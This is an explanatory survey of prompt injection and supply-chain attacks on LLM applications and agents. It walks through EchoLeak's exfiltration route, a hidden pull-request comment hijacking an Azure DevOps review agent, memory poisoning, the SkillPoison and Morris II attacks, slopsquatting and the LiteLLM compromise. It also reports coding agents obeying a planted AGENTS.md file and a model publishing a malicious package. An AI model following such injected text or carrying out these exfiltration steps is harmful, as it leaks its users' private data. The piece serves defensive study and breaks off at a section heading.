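# Prompt injection and supply-chain attacks on LLM systems, and how to follow the research on them

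## How LLM applications take in outside text and code

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a passage of text and produces a likely continuation. Companies use these models to build chatbots, search tools, coding assistants, and programs that read and answer mail. Nearly all of these applications depend on material that neither their developer nor their user wrote. The model reads web pages, documents and messages by strangers, and the system around it runs software that other people published.

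In a *prompt injection*, attackers write text that makes a model follow their instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In a *supply-chain attack*, they tamper with something the application installs or loads, such as a software package or a model file. An email assistant, for example, is exposed to both risks.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer Priya's question about refunds. The software around the model, called the *harness*, then builds the model's input. It starts with the developer's instructions, a fixed text on what the assistant is for and what it must never do. It adds a list of the available tools (search the mailbox, read a message, send a message), each with a short description, and then the employee's request. It also searches the company's files for passages about refunds and pastes in the best match, a step called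 *retrieval*.

The harness turns all of this into a single sequence of *tokens*, short chunks of text that the model handles as numbers. The *context window* is the stretch of tokens that a model can process at once. The model works only from these tokens and what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights.

OpenAI publishes the full layout that its gpt-oss models expect, so anyone can see how the text is joined. Each message opens with a special marker token and the name of a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The tool definitions sit inside the developer message as ordinary text, with their descriptions as comments. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it, fills in the arguments and ends with a token that signals the harness to stop generating. At this point the model has only written more text, and the tool has not run. The harness reads this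 *tool call*, runs the function, adds the result to the sequence as a tool message and feeds the whole sequence back to the model.

The assistant's model first writes a call to read Priya's message. The harness fetches the message and adds its text to the same sequence as the developer's rules, the employee's request and the refund policy. The model then writes a call to send a reply, and the harness sends the reply.

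An *agent* is a model that runs in such a loop with tools that act on the world. Agents keep state over many turns, and some keep it in long-term memory (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). A document that an agent reads today can therefore corrupt that memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later.

### Instructions and data

The assistant should treat Priya's email as data, because the employee wants it to read the email and hasn't asked it to do whatever Priya says. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) show that a model can fail to make this distinction even without an attacker. They simulated an email client on the model Phi-3-medium, instructed it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked for a summary. One email, a friendly note about a team-building event, asked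 its recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model wrote a call to send one.

They then turned the failure into a measure. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a harmless extra request *x*, the probe. Run the model *g* once with the probe among the data and once with the probe among the instructions, and compare the outputs:

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here D measures how much two output distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that simply concatenates its two inputs behaves the same way in both runs and scores zero.

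Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues check whether a telltale word appears in the output. In one test, the model must judge the sentiment of a business text that contains a probe, a question asking what a group of crows is called. If the output includes "murder", the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the text. The practical score considers only cases where the word appears when the probe is an instruction, and measures how often the word is absent when the same probe is data. The researchers built 9,160 such items. Every model they tested fell well short of clean separation, and better prompts and further training either helped little or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores themselves are out of date.

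OpenAI's format ranks role markers by authority, with system messages at the top and tool output at the bottom. The harness adds the marker, so a stranger who writes an email can't choose which one it gets. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models process these markers internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker.

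Ye and colleagues then applied this measure to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with correct markers, 83% without any markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as the user's words, so the style of the text outweighed the label. They found the same pattern for text that sounds like a user but arrives as tool output, such as an email containing commands. In one model, that text registered as 88% user and 9% tool.

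A classifier of this kind gives indirect evidence about what drives a model's behaviour. However, Ye and colleagues found that across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have seen this problem before in databases. A website that looks up users by name may paste whatever a visitor types into a command written in SQL, a database language. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it.

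A *parameterised query* prevents this. The program writes the command with a placeholder where the name belongs and passes the name separately, so the database treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped language models could work the same way, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that this separation was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the model architecture of the time.

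The fields failed because the separation ended at the interface. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that behind the interface there is "only ever 'next token'". A language model predicts what comes next from everything in its context, without handling commands and values differently as a database engine does. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and he calls the comparison dangerous for engineers who take comfort from it. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate into using its privileges. On that view, anyone who successfully attacks an assistant that can send mail can use it to send mail.

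Zverev and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Databases and processors also lacked a separation between instructions and data until engineers built one, and they see a formal definition as a first step towards doing so again. *ASIDE* (2025) attempts the next step. An ordinary model represents a word in the same way wherever it occurs, but *ASIDE* rotates the internal representation of every data token, so the network can distinguish data from instructions from the start. Models with this change scored better on the separation measure even without special safety training. Still, a better average over a test set offers much weaker protection than a parameterised query, which keeps instructions and data separate for every input.

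### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, followed instructions in the sentence instead. Willison saw a security flaw in every product that pastes user input into a prepared prompt, and named it after SQL injection. Willison (2025) stresses in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that he coined the term but did not discover the flaw. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people soon got it to threaten the president. On 16 September, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

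In all these cases the attacker typed straight into the application, which makes them *direct* prompt injections. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined *indirect* prompt injection, where the attacker never touches the application but plants instructions in content that the model will read while it works for another person. Using the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, they found that text on a web page could steer the model even when the human reader could not see it. They also described delivery by email, through code repositories, and through text that a user copies from a hostile site and pastes in. They compared processing untrusted text with a retrieval-equipped model to executing arbitrary code.

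Google uses the same division, and lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as typical carriers. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. Pasted text doesn't fit the division well because it arrives in the user's own message even though a stranger wrote it, and who wrote the text matters more to a defender than how it arrived.

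*Jailbreaking* is a different attack from prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces the distinction he drew. Jailbreaks "attempt to subvert safety filters built into the LLMs themselves", while prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into explaining what its maker trained it to refuse has jailbroken it. An email that makes an assistant forward the last ten invoices is a prompt injection, even though forwarding invoices is an ordinary task for an assistant. Zverev and colleagues point out that training a model to reject harmful requests does not address prompt injection, because the problem with an injected request is where it came from. Pillar Security, a vendor, notes that two widely used risk lists, OWASP's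 and MITRE ATLAS, include jailbreaking under prompt injection, so a product sold as "prompt injection protection" may cover either or both.

In October 2025, three years after prompt injection was named, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called it "a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*).

### The parts the assistant consists of

The outside material described so far reaches the assistant as text. The assistant itself is software, most of which its developer didn't write. Security engineers call the parts that came from elsewhere its *software supply chain*.

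The harness relies on *packages*, ready-made pieces of code from public registries such as npm and PyPI. Each package may pull in others, its *dependencies*, often automatically. The maintainers of any of these packages can publish a new version, and so can anyone who steals a maintainer's password. Code in a package runs with whatever permissions the harness has, so malicious code can act without first manipulating the model.

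The *model weights* are the numbers that training produced, and they determine what the model writes. A company that rents a model over the internet relies on the provider, who can replace the model. A company that downloads the weights relies on their publisher and on the site that hosts them.

Tools often come from outside too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and an *MCP server* is a program that offers tools through it. Under the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server gives the agent's software a list of tools on request. The list may vary with the permissions sent with the request, and it typically ends up in the model's context. The project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes labels that a server uses to declare, for example, that a tool only reads data or that it can destroy data. Whoever writes the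 server also writes these labels, so they are only as trustworthy as that person. Under an earlier specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), developers should distrust such descriptions unless they trust the server, and should treat tools as "arbitrary code execution".

That specification also requires the user's consent before any tool runs. But *Jumping the line* (Trail of Bits, 2025) explains that the tool descriptions are already in the context by then, so hostile instructions in a description (*tool poisoning*) can influence the model before the user has approved anything.

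An *agent skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in expense forms. Its author and anyone with write access to the folder or to the registry entry it came from can change it. *Configuration files* set which servers the harness starts and which actions it may take without asking, and some also hold standing instructions for the model. In a shared project, any contributor whose changes get accepted can edit these files.

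Web pages also have more than one author. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) traced the sources of 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems in a large public crawl of the web. Site operators had placed about 81% of them, contributors of content such as job postings 18%, and commenters and other users 2%.

### Table of entry points

| What enters | Who controls it | How it arrives |
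|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The application's developer | Text |
| User's request | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in | Text |
| Emails and calendar invitations | Anyone who can write to the user | Text |
| Web pages | The site's operator, contributors and commenters | Text |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to or edit the document store | Text |
| Tool output | The tool's operator, and the authors of the data it returns | Text |
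| Saved memory | The agent in earlier sessions, and so the authors of what it read then | Text |
| Messages from other agents | The operators of those agents, and the authors of what they read | Text |
| Packages and their dependencies | Maintainers, the registry, and anyone holding a maintainer's credentials | Code; also text if a coding agent reads the files |
| Model weights | The provider or publisher, and the hosting site | Numbers that shape the model's output; also code in file formats that allow it |
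| MCP servers | The server's author and operator | Both: descriptions and results as text, the server itself as code if it runs locally |
| Agent skills | The author, and anyone who can edit the folder or registry entry | Both, if the skill includes scripts |
| Configuration files | The developer, and anyone who can change the project | Both: standing instructions as text, and settings that make the harness start programs |

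## Indirect prompt injection, from hidden text to action

An indirect injection attack has five stages. An attacker places the text, an agent retrieves it, the model treats it as an instruction, a tool acts, and private data leaves the system or something in the system changes. Defenders can stop the attack by blocking any one of these stages.

### One attack, five stages

In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security described an attack that goes through all five. Microsoft publishes an MCP server that lets agents work in Azure DevOps, a service where software teams keep their code and review each other's changes. A contributor proposes a change by opening a *pull request*, which contains the change and a written description. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) explains how a contributor could use that description to reach projects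 they had no right to see.

The attacker first needs to write somewhere the agent will read. Here, permission to open a pull request was enough. Pull request descriptions in Azure DevOps can contain HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that browsers don't display. A human reviewer sees an ordinary change, but the interface that serves agents returns the comment too. A company can strip invisible text before an agent receives it. It can also limit who writes to a code project, but it can hardly limit who emails its employees.

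The text then has no effect until an agent reads it. In Manifold's demonstration, the reviewer asks a coding agent to look at the pull request, so the agent is certain to retrieve the text. In other systems, the text has to turn up in a search, and the attacker can't be sure that it will. A system can stop the attack at this step by excluding outsiders' material from searches unless the user asks for it, but then the assistant also misses answers that are in a customer's email.

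Next, the model has to follow the instructions in the text. Microsoft had prepared for this with *spotlighting*, which wraps outside content in markers to help the model tell it from instructions. Manifold read the server's source code and found that the tools for wiki pages and build logs used the wrapper, but the tool that returns pull requests did not. The Hacker News found the gap still open on 21 July. Closing it would make the attack less likely to work, but the model could still follow instructions inside the markers. An attacker also needs a jailbreak if the model is trained to refuse the requested action. Manifold didn't need one because coding agents routinely read wiki pages and post comments.

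The agent must also have tools that can do what the attacker wants, and permission to use them. This one used the reviewer's credentials, which permitted every call it made. It started an automated job in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the attacker could not open, and posted the page as a comment on the pull request. Manifold considers it normal for a reviewer to have more access than the pull request's author, because reviewers are often more senior. Manifold had also set the agent to run tools without asking for approval. A reviewer who had to approve each call might have noticed a strange one.

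Approval only helps if it comes from the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold also found, in the same month, that any other browser extension could forge the click that starts one of nine built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The extension could then make Claude read the user's mail and documents.

Finally, the attack has to produce a result, such as theft or sabotage. To steal data, the attacker needs a place to collect it, in this case the comments on their own pull request. Limits on where an agent may send data do little against sabotage, because the damage is complete as soon as the agent's tool deletes a file or pays a false invoice.

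### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three properties that together expose an agent to data theft: it has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over what it can read. Theft requires all three because without private data there is nothing to take, without untrusted content the attacker can't reach the model, and without outside communication the data can't leave.

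Of the three, the way to send data out is the easiest to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click, because the address can carry the stolen data. In the Azure DevOps attack, the data stayed within Microsoft's service but moved from a page the attacker could not open to a comment the attacker could read.

One product can supply the whole combination. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which an attacker can file, and private repositories, and it could create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Users can also create the combination by accident when they connect tools that are harmless separately, and Willison thinks MCP encourages them to mix tools this way. His list of earlier cases runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 through Google Bard, Amazon Q and Slack to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The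 vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which an attacker could extract data. This doesn't make the model harder to mislead, and no vendor can block that route for users who combine tools themselves.

The trifecta covers only data theft. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) includes a demonstration from August 2025 in which calendar invitations made Google's assistant operate smart-home devices, which did not require stealing any data. A company that has removed one of the three properties still needs to check what its agent can delete, buy or switch on.

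### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailbox, their documents, internal sites and Teams chats. So it had two parts of the trifecta by design: access to a great deal of private data, and exposure to email from anyone. The third part, a way to send data out, was much less obvious, because Copilot could not send email on its own and Microsoft removed outside links from its answers. Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, put most of its ingenuity into this third part when it developed the EchoLeak attack in January 2025.

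*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of the attack. It began with an email, which could come from any address. The email got past a classifier that Microsoft ran to keep injections from reaching the model. Ravia blames a shortage of good training data, because real injections can take any topic, tone or language. The email was also worded as if written to a person, so it looked much like ordinary mail.

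Copilot then had to retrieve the email. The victim didn't need to open or mention it, but did need to ask a question for which Copilot's search would return it. Such searches often represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space and return the passages nearest to the question, so an email about one subject turns up for few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email that touched on many office subjects. The group didn't know how the search worked internally, but assumed that Copilot would split the email into passages and index each one separately. The email did turn up for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't say how often, and the practical danger depended heavily on that.

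Now the email stood in the model's context beside the employee's own material. Following its instructions, the model picked out the most sensitive information it could find there and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an *LLM scope violation*: text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He thinks defenders should look for this in particular, an outside email that refers to data beyond itself, because it is a narrower target than malicious text in general. (His company sells a product based on the idea.)

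Stolen text placed in a web address reaches the attacker only when something requests that address. Aim Labs first had Copilot show a link, which the victim would have had to click. Copilot's filter should have removed the link but recognised only some of the ways a model can write one. Aim Labs then replaced the link with an image, because browsers request images automatically when they display an answer. The browser blocked the request because Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved domains. But the list was long and included a Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. The browser requested the image through Teams, which then sent the attacker's server a request with the stolen text in the address. Displaying the answer was enough to send the data, even though Copilot had called no tool that sends anything.

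According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, finished them on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs went public. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) confirms the January report and the June disclosure. Customers did not have to do anything, but they had been exposed for at least four months without knowing it, and according to Ravia no administrator's setting would have protected them.

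The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft rates it 9.3, or critical, and the US standards institute NIST rates it 7.5, or high. Both agree that an attacker could strike over the network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality would be high. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also counts effects beyond the flawed component and a small risk that data could be altered.

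Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 14 June 2025, and Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents' memory, describes EchoLeak as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration", but the evidence does not support this.

Ravia's claim to a first also needs some care. On the day of publication, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak differed in how little the victim had to do. In earlier attacks, users had typically pointed the chatbot at the hostile content themselves, or the attacker could steal only a narrow range of data.

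Reddy and Gujral also consider which defences would have stopped the attack. If Copilot had kept outside email apart from internal documents, the model would have had less chance to mix the two. Strict limits on what the browser may load would have blocked the image. These conclusions are theoretical. A note to their table of defences mentions tests, but elsewhere they state that they ran no experiments and did not reproduce the attack. Microsoft already had a list of approved domains, but it failed because one service on the list would forward requests to anyone.

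### Carriers other than plain text

The hidden comment in the Azure DevOps attack worked because the model read text that a person viewing the page couldn't see. Attackers can also hide text by matching its colour to the background or making it too small to notice. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison reports that the firm PromptArmor put instructions in one-pixel type on a web page disguised as a guide for programmers. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out through a second agent that controlled a browser.

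Some Unicode characters are invisible in many applications, but a model can still read them. In August 2024, researchers used them in an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that extracted login codes. Instructions can also be hidden in metadata. Brodt and colleagues list a November 2025 attack on AI browsers that placed instructions in the fragment of a web address (the part after the # sign), and others that used the text of calendar invitations. Attackers can also encode a message, or draw its letters with punctuation marks, hoping that a filter will miss what the model can still decipher.

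All of these carriers are text, so a program that receives exactly what the model receives can at least find the characters and remove them. Images and sound are harder to filter, because the instruction may not exist as text before the model processes the file. In October 2023 researchers hid writing in a picture and used it to change the answers of GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images. Researchers later placed instructions in images without knowing the model's internals, by sending it inputs and observing its outputs. The audio attack that Brodt and colleagues cite required full access to the model.

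They conclude that any format a model accepts can carry an injection, which is a sensible rule for design. But their collection of 36 incidents and studies gives little sign that attackers need formats other than text. Only one of the 36 entered through an image, and none through sound. The usual carriers are web pages, emails, documents and code projects, presumably because plain text works well enough.

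### Injections that stay

In the simplest case, an injection ends with the session. The model keeps nothing once the harness clears its context, so the attacker has to start again. Injected text can return in later sessions in two ways, which Brodt and colleagues distinguish by how the text gets back into the context.

In the first, the text sits in a place the agent searches, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a shared folder. EchoLeak used an email this way, which could be retrieved whenever a question matched it and was harmless otherwise. In the second, the attacker gets the text into the agent's long-term memory. ChatGPT and Gemini can both store facts about a user and add them to every later conversation, so a poisoned entry is included regardless of what the user asks. In September 2024 a researcher demonstrated this on ChatGPT with a web page that planted such an entry, after which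 later conversations also leaked.

*Memory poisoning* of this second kind requires an agent that can write to its memory in response to something it read, and a harness that later loads the entry regardless of its source. The attack can cause more than a wrong answer only if the later session also has access to tools or private data. As obvious defenses, a user could confirm the write, and the entry could include its source and an expiry date. The attack is harder to investigate than an ordinary injection because the conversation in which the damage appears may contain nothing suspicious.

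In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says researchers are still the main users of memory poisoning. He expects attackers to adopt it as a quiet way to stay in a system.

Attackers may already be trying something similar. Many coding agents follow standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the firm Forever Security found one disguised as engineering notes in a customer's downloads folder. It contained instructions to install a malicious package and steal session tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before any meaningful damage. It could not establish how the file got there, but suspects that a website dropped it through the browser. In the firm's own trials, both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code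 followed the file's instructions. Like a poisoned memory, such a file can affect any agent that starts in that folder until someone removes it.

### Bad lessons from good work

Some agents store not only facts but also skills, which they write by reviewing their past tasks and working out what led to success. An attacker who influences that process can leave the agent with a harmful habit. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when every example the agent learns from is a real success.

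Suppose an agent that prepares mailing lists repeatedly and correctly deletes rows with an empty address field. If it concludes that rows with any empty field are clutter, without limiting that rule to mailing lists, it will ruin the next customer database it works on, where an empty field means only that nobody has asked for that information yet.

Zhang and colleagues define the attacker's goal in these terms. Let *s* be the finished skill and *p* the behaviour that the attacker wants to spread. The attack succeeds if

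*p* ∈ Beh(*s*)  and  C*ₛ*(*p*) \ C(*p*) ≠ ∅

Beh(*s*) is the set of behaviours in the skill *s*, C*ₛ*(*p*) is the set of situations in which the skill applies behaviour *p*, and C(*p*) is the set of situations in which *p* is right. The backslash removes C(*p*) from C*ₛ*(*p*). In words, the skill contains the behaviour and applies it in at least one situation where it is wrong.

The attacker first chooses records of successful tasks in which the behaviour occurred naturally and made a large difference to the output. They attach a note to each record that credits the success to that behaviour. They then pick records from many kinds of task, so that the behaviour appears to be what the successes have in common, and the agent learns it from the records. The records contain no malicious command, and they pass a check of the results and a scan for suspicious words.

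Earlier attacks of this type tried to put the harmful behaviour directly into the records. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on two learning systems, in 36 trials. The systems rejected the material as unsafe in 24 trials, kept only part of the behaviour in 9, and saved the complete behaviour in a skill in 3. *SkillPoison* has a success rate of 95.71%.

For that figure, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker select which successful runs the agent learns from, up to a limit, and attach notes to them, but not change the runs, their results or the learning system. Someone who can only send the agent an email does not have this access. An insider, or an outside supplier of the records a company's agents learn from, is more likely to have it. Since each record is genuine, inspecting records one at a time helps a defender little. It is more useful to check the finished skill, particularly whether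 it still states when the behaviour applies.

### From one agent to another

Companies increasingly connect agents in chains, where each agent's output becomes the next one's input. For example, one agent reads documents, the next queries a database and a third writes the report. If the first agent passes on a planted instruction, the second may carry out a request that it would have refused directly from the attacker, because the request now comes from another agent in the chain.

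However, the instruction has to be in the text that is handed over, and an accurate summary of a document would tend to leave it out. Attackers can get around this by adding an order to copy the injected text. In March 2024 researchers built Morris II, a self-copying injection for email assistants. An infected assistant put the injected text into its outgoing mail, where the recipients' assistants could pick it up. That October another group showed the same kind of spread among agents within one system.

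In October 2026 news media reported a claim that a new class of attack had appeared. Over five months the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had found flaws in agent systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate, the French state's digital directorate and the US federal government. He named the method *protocol pivoting*. Agents use one protocol to reach tools and may use another to communicate with each other. An attacker who enters through one protocol can exploit the trust assumed in the other. According to Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026), such an attack is hard to notice because each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended.

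Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers this a variety of prompt injection rather than a new class of attack, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. A French-language report, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, classifies it the same way and adds that the first agent hit is often a minor helper, such as a translation module, with weak filters or none.

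The two flaws with published scores give little support to the claim of novelty. The more serious, rated 8 out of 10, was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. Its web client followed redirects to addresses inside the company's network without checking them properly, so an attacker could make it send requests to services that nobody outside should reach. This is called *server-side request forgery*, and security engineers knew about it long before there were agents. Google fixed it by restricting the permitted addresses. Rapid7's flaw scored 2.7, and the company fixed it in September. Each score rates a fault in one product, so neither measures how dangerous protocol pivoting is in general.

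Vervier's argument about the name is stronger, because the text enters as an injection and researchers had shown agents passing injections to each other two years earlier. Mohiuddin's work is still useful because it draws attention to the gap between protocols. According to the French report, each protocol protects its own entry point, but nobody monitors what passes between them. Whatever the attack is called, a defender can have each agent treat messages from other agents as no more trustworthy than any other outside text.

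### Injection as malware

Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, want to replace the term "prompt injection" because they think it suggests a single faulty input, comparable to SQL injection, and leads people to look for a single filter that will catch it. In their view, recent attacks resemble malware because they enter a system, persist, spread and then carry out the attacker's goal. They call such attacks *promptware* and divide them into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain" that analysts use for conventional intrusions. An attack can skip or combine stages.

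To test the idea they classified 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below adds up their entries.

| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model gets past its safety training or its developer's rules | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model, following the text, checks which data and tools are within reach | 1 |
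| Persistence | The text stays in a store or in memory and returns later | 17 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets a result, such as stolen data or running code | 36 |

By this count, 22 of the 36 cases went through four or more stages, although the paper's abstract gives 21 and its introduction 15. None went beyond five. The share with at least four stages rose from 0 of 3 in 2023 to 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. Brodt and colleagues see a steady evolution, but most of the rise came between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 has only three cases. They also selected prominent cases, so the shares can't be generalized to all attacks.

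The totals also depend on applying the stage labels loosely. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack because an email waiting in a mailbox is treated as persistence, and Copilot's mixing of outside and internal text is treated as privilege escalation. But Brodt and colleagues use privilege escalation to mean jailbreaking, and Ravia's account of EchoLeak contains no jailbreak. They accept that an attacker can skip this stage by asking for something the model would do anyway.

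In the collection, every case of the chain's middle stages (reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, and lateral movement) is so far a demonstration by researchers who wanted to expose a weakness. Reconnaissance is the rarest of these stages, followed by command and control. In October 2024, a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a GitHub page for new commands. In January 2026, other researchers made Microsoft Copilot take commands from an attacker's server in much the same way, within a single session.

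The clearest financial loss in the collection came from a direct injection, which involved none of these stages. In November 2024, someone wrote directly to Freysa, an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, and got it to pay out $47,000.

Attackers may have little need for the more elaborate stages. In two of the demonstrations, against Anthropic's computer-using Claude and the coding agent Devin, the injection only got a program running on the machine. Conventional malware then gave the attacker remote control from outside the model, where a company's existing security tools might detect it.

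## Compromised packages, model files and build systems

Code in a software package runs with the permissions of whoever installs it. On a machine that runs an LLM application, those permissions often let the code read the keys to model providers, cloud accounts and company data.

### Routes into a package

The easiest attack is *typosquatting*, which means publishing a malicious package under a name that resembles a popular one and waiting for someone to mistype the popular name. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the Python registry arrives in new packages, and 700 to 800 new projects appear there every day. A malicious new package harms only people who pick the wrong name or follow a bad recommendation.

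Stealing a maintainer's password or publishing token can do more damage, because thousands of programs may already use the package, and many install its newest version automatically. PyPI describes a cycle in which malware collects tokens from developers' machines, and attackers use those tokens to put malware into the packages the developers maintain.

Attackers can also compromise a project through its *build pipeline*, the automated service that tests, assembles and publishes the code. One GitHub setting, `pull_request_target`, starts a pipeline when an outsider proposes a change, but gives the pipeline the project's permissions. If the pipeline runs the proposed code, that code gets those permissions too. PyPI advises projects to avoid the setting.

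### Package names that models invent

Coding models have made a variant of typosquatting possible, which Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named *slopsquatting*. A model sometimes writes code that depends on a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone else to get the same suggestion.

*We Have a Package for You!*, a 2025 USENIX Security Symposium paper by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, measured how often models name packages that don't exist. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. They collected the packages in each piece's installation commands, asked the model which packages the code needed, and looked up the names in the registries. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist, and 205,474 different names were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7%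 for open ones.

An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if models suggest it again. To measure how often they do, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find useful names by asking a model common programming questions and noting which packages it invents.

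The study measured how often models name packages that don't exist, and did not count attacks that exploit this. It tested models from 2024 or earlier, so its rates probably don't hold for current ones. It also undercounts slightly, because it would treat an invented name as real if an attacker had already registered it. For the same reason, a coding agent can't rule out an attack by checking that a package exists before installing it. SC Media reports that in 2026 an Anthropic model under evaluation published a malicious package to PyPI after reading setup instructions that named a nonexistent dependency.

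### How the attackers reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. Developers and their pipelines install it 15 to 20 million times a week.

The attack on it began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy in their build pipelines. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the breach to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfigured pipeline and took a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines, so pipelines set to use an old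 version got new, malicious code. This code stole credentials before running the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected.

LiteLLM's pipeline also ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that turned this into a compromise of their own package. The pipeline did not specify a Trivy version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived PyPI publishing credentials that the scanner could read but did not need.

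On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and they uploaded 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so a developer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the Trivy connection as the company's belief, while PyPI states it as fact.

### What the package did

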